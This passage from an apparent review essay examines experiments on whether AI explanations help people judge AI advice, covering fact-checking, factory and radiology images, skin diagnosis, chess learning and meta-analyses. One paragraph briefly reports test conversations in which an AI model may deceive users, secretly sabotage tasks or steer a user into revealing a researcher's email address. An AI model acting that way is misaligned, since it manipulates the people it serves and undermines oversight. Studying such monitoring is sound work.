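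How hard a suggestion is to check seems to explain some of the variation between questions. On questions about long stories, individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, and Xu and colleagues think the suggestions gave people something specific to look for in the text. Suggestions about obscure facts were harder to check because people had to search the web. On eight of the 30 obscure-fact questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people with help got the answer wrong, although most people without help had got it right. This fits the argument about checking, but the researchers worked out the pattern by reading the questions afterwards, and the final test had only 16 story questions.

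### Source documents and explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking should fit Fok and Weld's argument well, because a source can show whether a claim is true. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could click to open the two documents on which these were based. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific passages in the documents.

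Warren and colleagues first planned to ask people whether each claim was true. In early trials, people just read the documents and mostly ignored the AI, so the final version gave them five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The results therefore show how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts, but not how often they correctly judged whether a claim was true.

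| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones, by 37 to 39 points. Explanations made no significant difference to this gap, but people who had them opened fewer documents. They may have saved themselves some reading without becoming worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

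Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is possible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from the effects of the claims or the instructions. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. These figures show what participants valued, but they don't measure what improved their choices.

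### Checking AI output at work

For someone whose job is to check AI output, a source passage next to the answer is probably more useful than a fluent argument for it. People are also more likely to check a source when it is convenient. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which the AI gave links to outside pages and only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

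A source can mislead too. One claim in the experiment, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, came from a shortened version of a real quotation. The full quotation said this only of badly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A checker who saw only the shortened version would have confirmed a false claim. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics.

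For many decisions, such as whether to lend to someone who may not repay next year, people can't look up the answer. The AI's confidence can then help them decide where to spend their time, as it could have on the beer reviews, but only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge 306 conversations in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving a user or secretly sabotaging a task. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Before relying on an AI's confidence, an organisation can test on past cases whether it is lower when the AI is wrong.

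It can also find out where its staff catch things that the AI misses. The AI was wrong and the majority of people were right on only 8.9% of the questions that Xu and colleagues used to combine human and AI answers. Some of the deception cases were more promising. In one set of conversations, people noticed when an assistant was steering a user towards giving away a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. There were few such cases, but they suggest that giving people and the AI different things to look for might improve judgements more than having the AI explain itself.

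## Professionals judging images in factories and clinics

Almost all the participants so far were online workers doing an unfamiliar job. Someone who has inspected circuit boards for ten years might get more out of an explanation, because she knows what a fault looks like and can compare the AI's reasons with what she sees. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested factory workers and radiologists, and both groups did better with explanations. In a study of skin diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, doctors did best when they saw the AI's prediction with no explanation, which seems to suggest the opposite.

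### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The factory experiment took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers, who averaged 13.8 years' experience. Each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and could compare every board with a picture of one without defects. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board.

The AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 meant a likely defect. In the prediction-only condition, 22 workers saw only the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board that looked different from faultless boards. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards, but nobody told the workers how accurate it was.

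Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approves every board scores 50% on this measure, although she is right about 86% of them. Workers scored 88.6% with the quality score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. With the heatmap, they also caught 93% of the defects instead of 82%, and they were no slower.

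The AI scored 95.6% by itself, so workers who saw its score without a heatmap would have done better by always accepting its verdicts. They rejected 6.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 1.4% in the heatmap group. The heatmap group also overruled 96.9% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4% in the group without heatmaps. If the heatmap had only made the AI more persuasive, workers would have overruled fewer wrong verdicts, so it seems to have helped them judge the AI's advice.

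Ordinary accuracy, the share of boards judged correctly, was about 98.6% in the heatmap group and about 93.3% in the other group. Nearly all of that gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct verdicts, because the AI made so few mistakes. The difference in how often the groups overruled the AI is based on five boards and amounts to about half a board per worker.

The same thing happened, however, when Senoner and colleagues gave the boards to 430 online workers. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without help, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The heatmap raised the share of wrong verdicts they overruled from 65.8% to 79.1%. Factory workers were better at the job, but the heatmap added 7.7 points for them and 6.3 for people who had never worked there, a difference well within the margin of error. (Only half of the 861 people who started the online version made it into the final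 sample, so those who remained were probably more careful than most.)

### Chest X-rays

In the medical experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. The AI again gave a score, and 52 of the radiologists also saw a heatmap made with GradCAM, which colours the regions that most influence a prediction. The AI was right about 45 of the images but missed two of the seven lesions.

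Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the 43 healthy X-rays, the average radiologist raised about 14 without the heatmap and 10 with it.

This gain looks much more like persuasion. Radiologists with the heatmap accepted 82.1% of the AI's correct verdicts, up from 72.4%, but overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. Overall, they followed the AI about 9.4 points more often. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula (2p − 1)d gives a gain of 7.5 points in ordinary accuracy from that increase. The actual gain was about 8 points.

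The drop in overruling is only a third of an image per radiologist, so it may be due to chance. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help experts overrule wrong advice, but the X-ray results show no sign of this. The radiologists also didn't know how accurate the AI was. In the hotel experiment, a sentence about accuracy had as much effect as a heatmap, and it might have here too.

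### Lay people looking at moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* paper, describes one experiment with lay people and another with doctors. In the lay experiment, 623 people each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

The prediction-only group saw the AI's label and its confidence. Other groups also saw a heatmap, three similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V played no part in the diagnosis. It received the photograph and the label, with instructions to explain the diagnosis, so whenever the label was wrong, its explanation supported a wrong diagnosis. For example, when the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The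 shape of one half does not match the other half".

People who answered alone before seeing the AI's output got 69.7% right at first and 75.8% after seeing it. The table shows how much each group's accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
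| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the label alone, the written explanation raised people's scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is significant by itself, but the explanation significantly widened the gap between people's scores on right and wrong labels. Overall, it raised scores by 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3.4 that persuasion alone would produce. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would lower overall scores if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

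Lay people also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy by 9 points more than similar images did and about 12 points more than heatmaps did. Written explanations had no such advantage when the explanations were good.

The effect on confidence is less clear. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the written explanations increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong. In the preprint, confidence over all images rose by 1.9 points both with the written explanation and with the label alone. When the AI was wrong, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was weaker with written explanations than with the other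 kinds of help. That could happen without anyone becoming more confident, since their accuracy fell. It is a reason to trust a lay person's confidence less, but weak evidence that a written explanation makes people surer of a wrong answer than a label alone does.

### Primary care doctors and skin disease

The doctors had a much harder task. Xu, Hu and colleagues showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions and asked them to type up to three possible diagnoses for each. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time.

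The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would be right in about 79% of them. In testing, its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 48%. With its help, the doctors' accuracy rose by about 21 points to roughly 33%, far below what they would have scored by copying its answers.

The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with the heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with the written explanation. Explanations therefore brought no visible benefit over the prediction alone. The finding that clinicians do best with no explanation is based on this ranking, which could easily be luck because the study split 153 doctors among eight groups, about 19 in each. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points less with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

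HospiMedica International also reports that clinicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. In the preprint, wrong advice changed clinicians' accuracy by about two points at most, while it lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points. But someone who is right 11.5% of the time has few correct answers to lose. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has relied on bad advice, but her score stays the same. A better test would count how often doctors typed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

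Xu, Hu and colleagues compared doctors with 320 medical students on the same task. They call people "deferential" if they were correct only on cases where the AI was correct, and this was 6.7 percentage points more common among students than doctors. The definition works well for lay people choosing between two answers, because anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong must have agreed with it. On the doctors' task, it also includes people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then typed a different wrong one. The students may therefore have been less skilled rather than more trusting.

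The written explanations may also have helped doctors judge when they were right. With them, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when doctors had no AI. Part of that improvement could come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanations. But when the AI was wrong, confidence also tracked accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of help. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

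### Answering before seeing the AI

About half the participants in the skin study first answered without the AI. The others saw the AI's output from the start, then reviewed their answers with that output hidden. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and call their results "clear evidence" for this.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the AI's answer first and people who gave their own answer first. The gap was half a point for lay people and two points for doctors. Deferential people were more common when the AI came first, by 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among doctors with written explanations, but these differences were not significant either. Asking for a first answer may still be a sensible precaution where following a wrong diagnosis would do serious harm, but it can also lower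 accuracy, as it did in the image-labelling experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed.

### Why the results differ

The table compares each explanation with the AI's output alone. It uses ordinary accuracy to put the studies on one scale. For the circuit boards and X-rays, that accuracy can be calculated from how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong verdicts.

| Participants and explanation | AI's accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
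|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, heatmap | 97.5% | +5.2 | +10.5 |
| Online workers on the same boards, heatmap | 97.5% | +2.6 | +13.3 |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 90% | +8.0 | −6.9 |
| Lay people judging moles, written | 83% | +2.9 | −6.5 |
| Doctors diagnosing skin disease, written | 79% | −8.1 | +2.8 |

Explanations clearly helped people catch the AI's mistakes only on the circuit boards, which were also the easiest images to check. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The heatmap pointed to a spot, and the worker could compare it with the same spot on a faultless board. If the parts matched, the alarm was false. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, so a coloured patch shows her where to look, but she must still decide whether the shadow there is a lesion. Similarly, a sentence that correctly describes a mole's irregular shape may not settle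 whether the mole is cancer.

I think this best explains the difference between the boards and the X-rays, but the experiments don't isolate it. The heatmaps also came from different methods. On the boards, the colours showed how far each part differed from normal, which is close to what the worker was looking for. On the X-rays, GradCAM showed what influenced the model, which may or may not be a lesion.

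The AI's accuracy explains some of the differences, even if people react to explanations the same way. If lay people had reacted the same way to written explanations from an AI that was right 97.5% of the time, they would have gained about 4.5 points instead of 2.9. The AI's accuracy can't explain the doctors' result, because their estimated accuracy with written explanations was lower even when the AI was right.

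The form of the explanation is a less likely reason for the studies' different results. Doctors who saw heatmaps also gained about four points less than those who saw only the prediction. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the radiologists', so the two studies may not conflict.

The order of presentation may have influenced how much the explanations mattered, but this is conjecture. Senoner and colleagues showed the AI's output from the start, while the gains in the skin study come from people who had already answered alone. Those people may have held on to their first answers, in which case an explanation would have had less effect, good or bad. Neither study tested whether an explanation adds more in one order than in the other.

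How much expertise matters is also unclear. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author of the skin study, told HospiMedica International that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but the doctors and lay people did different tasks, and the preprint warns against comparing them directly. In the circuit-board task, which allows a fairer comparison, the heatmap helped trained and untrained people by similar amounts.

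Experts should have a bigger advantage when an explanation points to something that only they can judge, such as a shadow on a lung. To test this, researchers would have to show the same X-rays and heatmaps to untrained people. Senoner and colleagues used the circuit boards for their online version because healthy chests vary so much that an untrained person would have nothing to compare an X-ray with.

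## Whether people do better after the explanations are removed

The radiologists and factory workers made all their judgements with the AI's output on the screen. We can't tell from their scores whether they learned anything, because someone who copies a good answer gets the same mark as someone who understands it. To find out, researchers have to test people again without the AI's output. People might learn to do the task themselves from an explanation even if it adds nothing while they can see the AI's answer.

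People may also improve just by practising, so to show that explanations helped them learn, a group that saw explanations has to do better than both a group that practised without AI and a group that saw only the AI's predictions.

### Chess lessons from a computer

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) ran such a test with 60 chess novices over three days. The novices played short endgames against the chess program Stockfish, which always made its best move. Each day they played three games without help, three with help and three without. The study scored only the games played without help.

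One group never had any help. A second, the prediction-only condition, saw the best move highlighted. A third also read a reason for the move, drawn from the factors Stockfish uses to score a position, such as danger to the king. The fourth read fuller reasons. Stockfish's scoring formula had no term for checkmate, so Das and Chernova added checkmates, checks and captures.

Only the group with the fuller reasons did significantly better than people who practised alone, both in games won and in the quality of its moves. It also won more games than the group with highlighted moves, though its moves were not significantly better. The group with the simpler reasons did not do significantly better than either of these two comparison groups.

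So people can learn from explanations, but it is less clear which part of the explanations helped them here. The extra content came from the researchers' knowledge of chess, not from how Stockfish had chosen the move. That content may be what helped people learn, but the group given fuller reasons did not play significantly better than the group given simpler ones. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

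*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested more directly whether the content of an explanation matters. It used chess puzzles built on two tactics: the fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When people made a wrong move during practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation.

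| Explanation in practice | Practice score | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Scores are higher for people who solve a puzzle faster and in fewer moves. Someone who solves a two-move puzzle without a mistake scores 0.129 if they take 30 seconds and 0.102 if they take 48.

On the test, after the explanations were removed, people who had read useful explanations did significantly better than people who had read empty ones, but not significantly better than people who had read none. During practice, with the explanations available, people given empty explanations had scored significantly higher than people given none, much as random highlights had raised scores on the hotel reviews. Measuring performance only during practice would have made the empty explanations look at least as good as the useful ones.

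Shymanski and colleagues left out puzzles that people did not finish, spent more than five minutes on or got wrong more than ten times. This removed 44% of the test puzzles. The share was almost the same in every group, so the exclusions probably did not favour any of them, but readers can learn little from the scores about people who got stuck.

### Help that leaves nothing behind

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), 1,200 online workers sorted photographs of wild bees into three species that are easy to confuse. They judged ten photographs alone, ten with a neural network's help and ten more alone. All six groups were more accurate with help, but the four that also saw explanations did no better than the two that didn't. Once the help was removed, no group was noticeably more accurate than it had been at the start.

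The groups did differ in how often they followed the network's wrong predictions.

| What people saw | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Both, with visual features marked as relevant or not (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Both, with visual features marked as relevant or not (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Both, with three similar photographs (gradient similarity) | 63.0% |
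| Both, with three similar photographs (representer points) | 69.1% |

Everyone who saw an explanation also saw the network's confidence, so 52.3% is the fairer baseline. Compared with that, similar photographs raised overreliance by 11 to 17 points, while marked features lowered it slightly. The photographs showed bees that the network had classified in a similar way, so when it was wrong, people saw three lookalikes that seemed to confirm the mistake. A beginner would have had trouble spotting what was different about them.

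Chiaburu and colleagues also report that users' "uncertainty" fell when they had help, and conclude that people felt more certain. But they measured the entropy, or spread, of the answers that different people gave to the same photograph, not trial confidence. This spread is zero if everyone chooses the same species, even if they are all guessing, and as large as it can be if a third of the people choose each species, even if they are all sure. Showing everyone the same prediction would make their answers more alike whether or not anyone felt surer.

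Nobody learned. The workers earned six cents a batch, which gave them little reason to study bees, and they may have been tired by the last ten photographs. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) argue in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* that people don't learn because, once they have a recommendation, they don't need to think about the explanation.

Gajos and Mamykina asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times: before, during and after help from a simulated AI that was always right. They measured learning as a share of the improvement still possible, so going from 60% correct to 70% counts as 0.25.

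In one study's first experiment, with 251 people, participants made better choices while they had an AI recommendation with an explanation. Their learning afterwards was 0.21, about the same as the 0.19 for facts where they had only been told whether their answer was right. In a second experiment, making people answer first did not help. In a third, with 221 people, the AI gave only the explanation, so people had to work out which meal it favoured. Learning was 0.34, compared with 0.14 without the AI, and people also made better choices while they had the help. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result.

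This is good evidence that people can learn from an explanation when they have to use it. It is weaker evidence that removing the recommendation helped, because the two designs were in separate experiments with different participants. The screen without a recommendation also had arrows pointing to the explanation, while the arrows on the other screens pointed to the answer. If the AI makes mistakes, people might learn false facts just as well.

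### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Leaving out the AI's answer is not always practical. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. Their 628 participants chose which of seven exercises would best suit fictional people with different goals and abilities. Ordinary explanations gave reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive ones compared it with the exercise a lay person would probably have picked. For someone who wants to lose weight, a contrastive explanation might give reasons why running is better than pilates.

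Participants answered five questions alone, 14 under their assigned condition and then five more alone. On the last five, after adjustment for earlier scores, people who had practised without AI got 32% right, those given ordinary explanations got 39% and those given contrastive explanations got 47%. The contrastive group did significantly better than both other groups, but it beat the group without AI by less than one question out of five.

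The ordinary explanations may also have taught people something. Their seven-point gain was not significant after Buçinca and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the uncorrected interval excluded zero. But the researchers removed people who scored close to chance from the AI groups only, which could make those groups look better against unaided practice. This removal should matter much less when comparing the two kinds of explanation.

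Learning more did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes while they had its help. Both groups followed 58% of its wrong recommendations.

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had people play three scored games, watch an expert program play, then play three more. In Connect 4, where players try to get four discs in a row, the explanations named the purpose of each move, such as blocking the opponent. People who read them improved by 0.22 points a move, or 0.26 when experts had defined the purposes directly. Three other groups, who saw no explanation, only the move, or the move with its calculated value, did slightly worse than before.

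The same method gave several reasons for almost every action in Lunar Lander, a game where players fire engines to land a spacecraft. People who read all of the reasons did not improve, and their scores changed by −0.04, about the same as without any explanation (−0.05). When the researchers kept only the reasons that mattered at that moment and grouped repeated actions, scores rose by 0.16.

The Connect 4 scores may have risen because people learned to make the moves the researchers rewarded, without winning more often. The score gave points for blocks, three-in-a-rows and central moves as well as wins, and the explanations named these same moves.

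### After the chatbot is gone

A chatbot can give an answer, an explanation or a hint, depending on what people ask for. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform after losing access to one. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, some participants could use GPT-5 while solving problems and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

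| Task | Solved after AI help | Solved after working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone received help, and the gap shrank to six points.

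In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This suggests that asking for an explanation is less harmful than asking for an answer. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have been more willing to make an effort. To separate the effect of explanations from that of effort, researchers would have to assign some people bare answers and others answers with explanations.

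Students show a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group in maths practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that a version designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss, however. In the study, 111 people used a chatbot for one Othello puzzle and 100 others played without it. Everyone then played two more puzzles alone. The chatbot group finished with an average of 0.25 more discs per game on a 64-square board, with an interval from 0.6 fewer to 1.1 more. Within that group, people who had explained their own thinking to the chatbot tended to do better later,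 and people who had asked it for moves tended to do worse. Here too, people chose how to use the chatbot, so their choices may not have caused the difference.

Nearly all these tests took place within minutes of the help, so they give little evidence of whether any gain or loss lasts. A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), followed people who discussed true and false claims with a chatbot over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with the chatbot, but their accuracy without it declined over the month. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the decline.

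### How much people thought they had improved

Several of these researchers also asked participants to rate how well they had done. Participants did not estimate their scores, but the ratings can still show whether those who felt they had done better actually had.

In the Othello study, everyone played two puzzles alone. Afterwards, people who had earlier used the chatbot rated their success at 2.95 on average, compared with 2.51 for the others, although both groups had played about equally well. The chatbot had helped its users play better in the first puzzle, and some of their feeling of success from that puzzle may have carried over.

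The chess novices answered a more direct question at the end of each day, about whether their performance had improved in that session. On all three days, the group with the fuller reasons gave higher ratings than both the unaided group and the group with highlighted moves. It had also played better than the unaided group, so its ratings had some basis. But from the second day on, it also gave higher ratings than the group with simpler reasons, although it had not played significantly better than that group. The group with simpler reasons gave higher ratings than the unaided group on the first two days, again without playing significantly better.

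The question was also about improvement within one session, but Das and Chernova found that performance changed significantly only across days, not within sessions. People may have been rating how much they felt they had been taught.

In *State2Explanation*, by contrast, people's ratings of their own improvement differed little between groups. Most people in every group agreed that their play had improved after watching the expert, even in the group that saw no explanations, whose average score fell slightly. If the changes in score followed a bell curve, about 43% of the Connect 4 players without explanations did better the second time, compared with nearly 90% of those who read the program's explanations.

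Das and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. That would be hard to establish without comparing these players with more skilled ones. A simpler possibility is that watching an expert feels instructive. The statement people rated also mentioned both the expert's play and the expert's reasoning, so people could easily agree with it even if they found only one of them useful.

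The puzzle solvers were no better at noticing what had helped them. Those who read empty explanations and those who read useful ones did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations had explained.

Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned among those who had AI help. People who read ordinary explanations felt more competent than those who had practised alone, but had not learned significantly more. Another group chose an exercise first, then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They learned significantly more than people who had practised alone, but felt no more competent.

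## What the pooled studies show

Explanations added about ten points to people's accuracy on the hotel reviews, about five for factory workers checking circuit boards, and nothing on the beer reviews. Some of that variation comes from differences between the tasks and some from chance, since many of these experiments had 100 people or fewer in each group. A meta-analysis reduces the effect of chance by combining many experiments. Researchers search for every study that meets set criteria, convert the results to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise results.

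### A common scale

The usual scale is the standardised mean difference:

**standardised mean difference = difference between the groups' average scores ÷ standard deviation of individual scores**

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their group's average. If people average 73% with an explanation and 70% without one, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the standardised mean difference is 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. Multiplying that difference by the standard deviation converts it back into points.

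*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first meta-analysis of AI explanations. In the experiments it used to compare AI advice with and without explanations, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from about 5 to 12 percentage points. A more recent meta-analysis estimated that adding an explanation raises accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which is about half a point to one point for that range. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the gain is 0.9 points, or about one more correct answer in every 110 questions.

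The conversion is rough, partly because the standard deviation of scores depends on the length of the test. If everyone has a 70% chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on a 20-question test and 3 on a 200-question test. A three-point gain would then be 0.3 standard deviations on the short test and 0.9 on the long one, although the explanation helped equally on both.

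An effect of 0.09 is also far too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 in each group, they would have that chance only if the effect were about 0.4, or four points. A single experiment that finds no significant benefit may therefore have missed a small one.

### Explanations against bare advice

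Schemmer and colleagues found 393 articles, but only nine met their criteria and reported enough detail to pool. Adding explanations to the AI's answer raised people's scores by an estimated 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped or hurt. Compared with no help at all, AI advice with explanations raised scores by 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79).

Schemmer and colleagues also report that AI help with explanations works better on text than on tables of data (0.72 against 0.01). These figures come from comparisons with people who had no help, so the difference may be due to the AI's answers being more useful on the text tasks, not to the explanations. The result for tables comes from only two articles.

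In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. Each participant worked under only one condition. Haag left out experiments in which people had to guess what the AI would predict, since someone can be good at that without making better decisions.

AI advice with explanations raised scores by 0.52 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.76) compared with no help, but by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) compared with the AI's answer alone. If the standard deviation is 10 points, these are gains of about five points and one point. The two estimates come from partly different experiments, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the AI's answer.

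Even the one-point gain may not reflect better judgement. If an AI is right 80% of the time on a task with two options, people who follow it 1.5 percentage points more often would gain 0.9 points of accuracy (1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2)) without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, so the result cannot show whether people followed the AI more often or caught more of its mistakes. Haag also could not test whether explanations helped more with accurate AIs, because the studies did not provide suitable data.

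### Weaker studies and larger gains

Haag rated the 33 studies in these articles for risk of bias, the chance that a flaw in a study's design or reporting distorted its result. Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned treatment, how much data was missing, how they measured the outcome and whether they reported results selectively.

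The most common problem was that studies reported too little about how people were assigned to groups. Some researchers also excluded participants after assigning them, which can make the groups differ even if the assignment was random. Such exclusions probably inflated the gap in the first chatbot experiment with fractions.

The table shows Haag's estimates of what explanations added to the AI's answer alone. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 10 points.

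| Studies | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | +0.9 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | +0.5 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | +1.1 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | +2.8 |
| Highlights and other feature weights | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) | +1.1 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | +0.7 |
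| Counterfactuals | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) | −0.2 |

The studies at high risk of bias reported the largest gains, and the differences between the three risk levels were significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer significant. The low-risk studies are the best evidence, and they suggest an average effect between a loss of half a point and a gain of a point and a half, so a large average benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

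The evidence is too weak to conclude that poor methods produced the larger gains, because only four studies were at high risk and they may have used tasks or AIs that suited explanations better. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies reported a larger benefit than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. Haag also looked for signs that researchers had published mainly favourable results, and found none.

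### Kinds of explanation

Only highlights and other feature weights brought a significant gain, but this does not show that they work better than similar examples or counterfactuals, because Haag's test found no significant difference among the three. There is less evidence on similar examples and counterfactuals, so their intervals are wide, and either kind could help or hurt by a couple of points. Haag concludes that the type of explanation "does not systematically affect" performance, which is a stronger claim than these intervals justify.

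Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit theory. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone explore how to change an outcome but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible and resembles Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people check an answer. But Haag did not measure how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis does not test the idea.

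The three types also leave out written arguments like those a chatbot gives. These arguments had some of the largest effects in the individual experiments, both good and bad, so Haag's average is a poor guide to their effects.

### People and AI against the better of the two

An explanation might still help people and AI do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this complementary performance in 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

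People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI at the task, working together beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, people working with it fell short of its score by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with the same accuracy on both.

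| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
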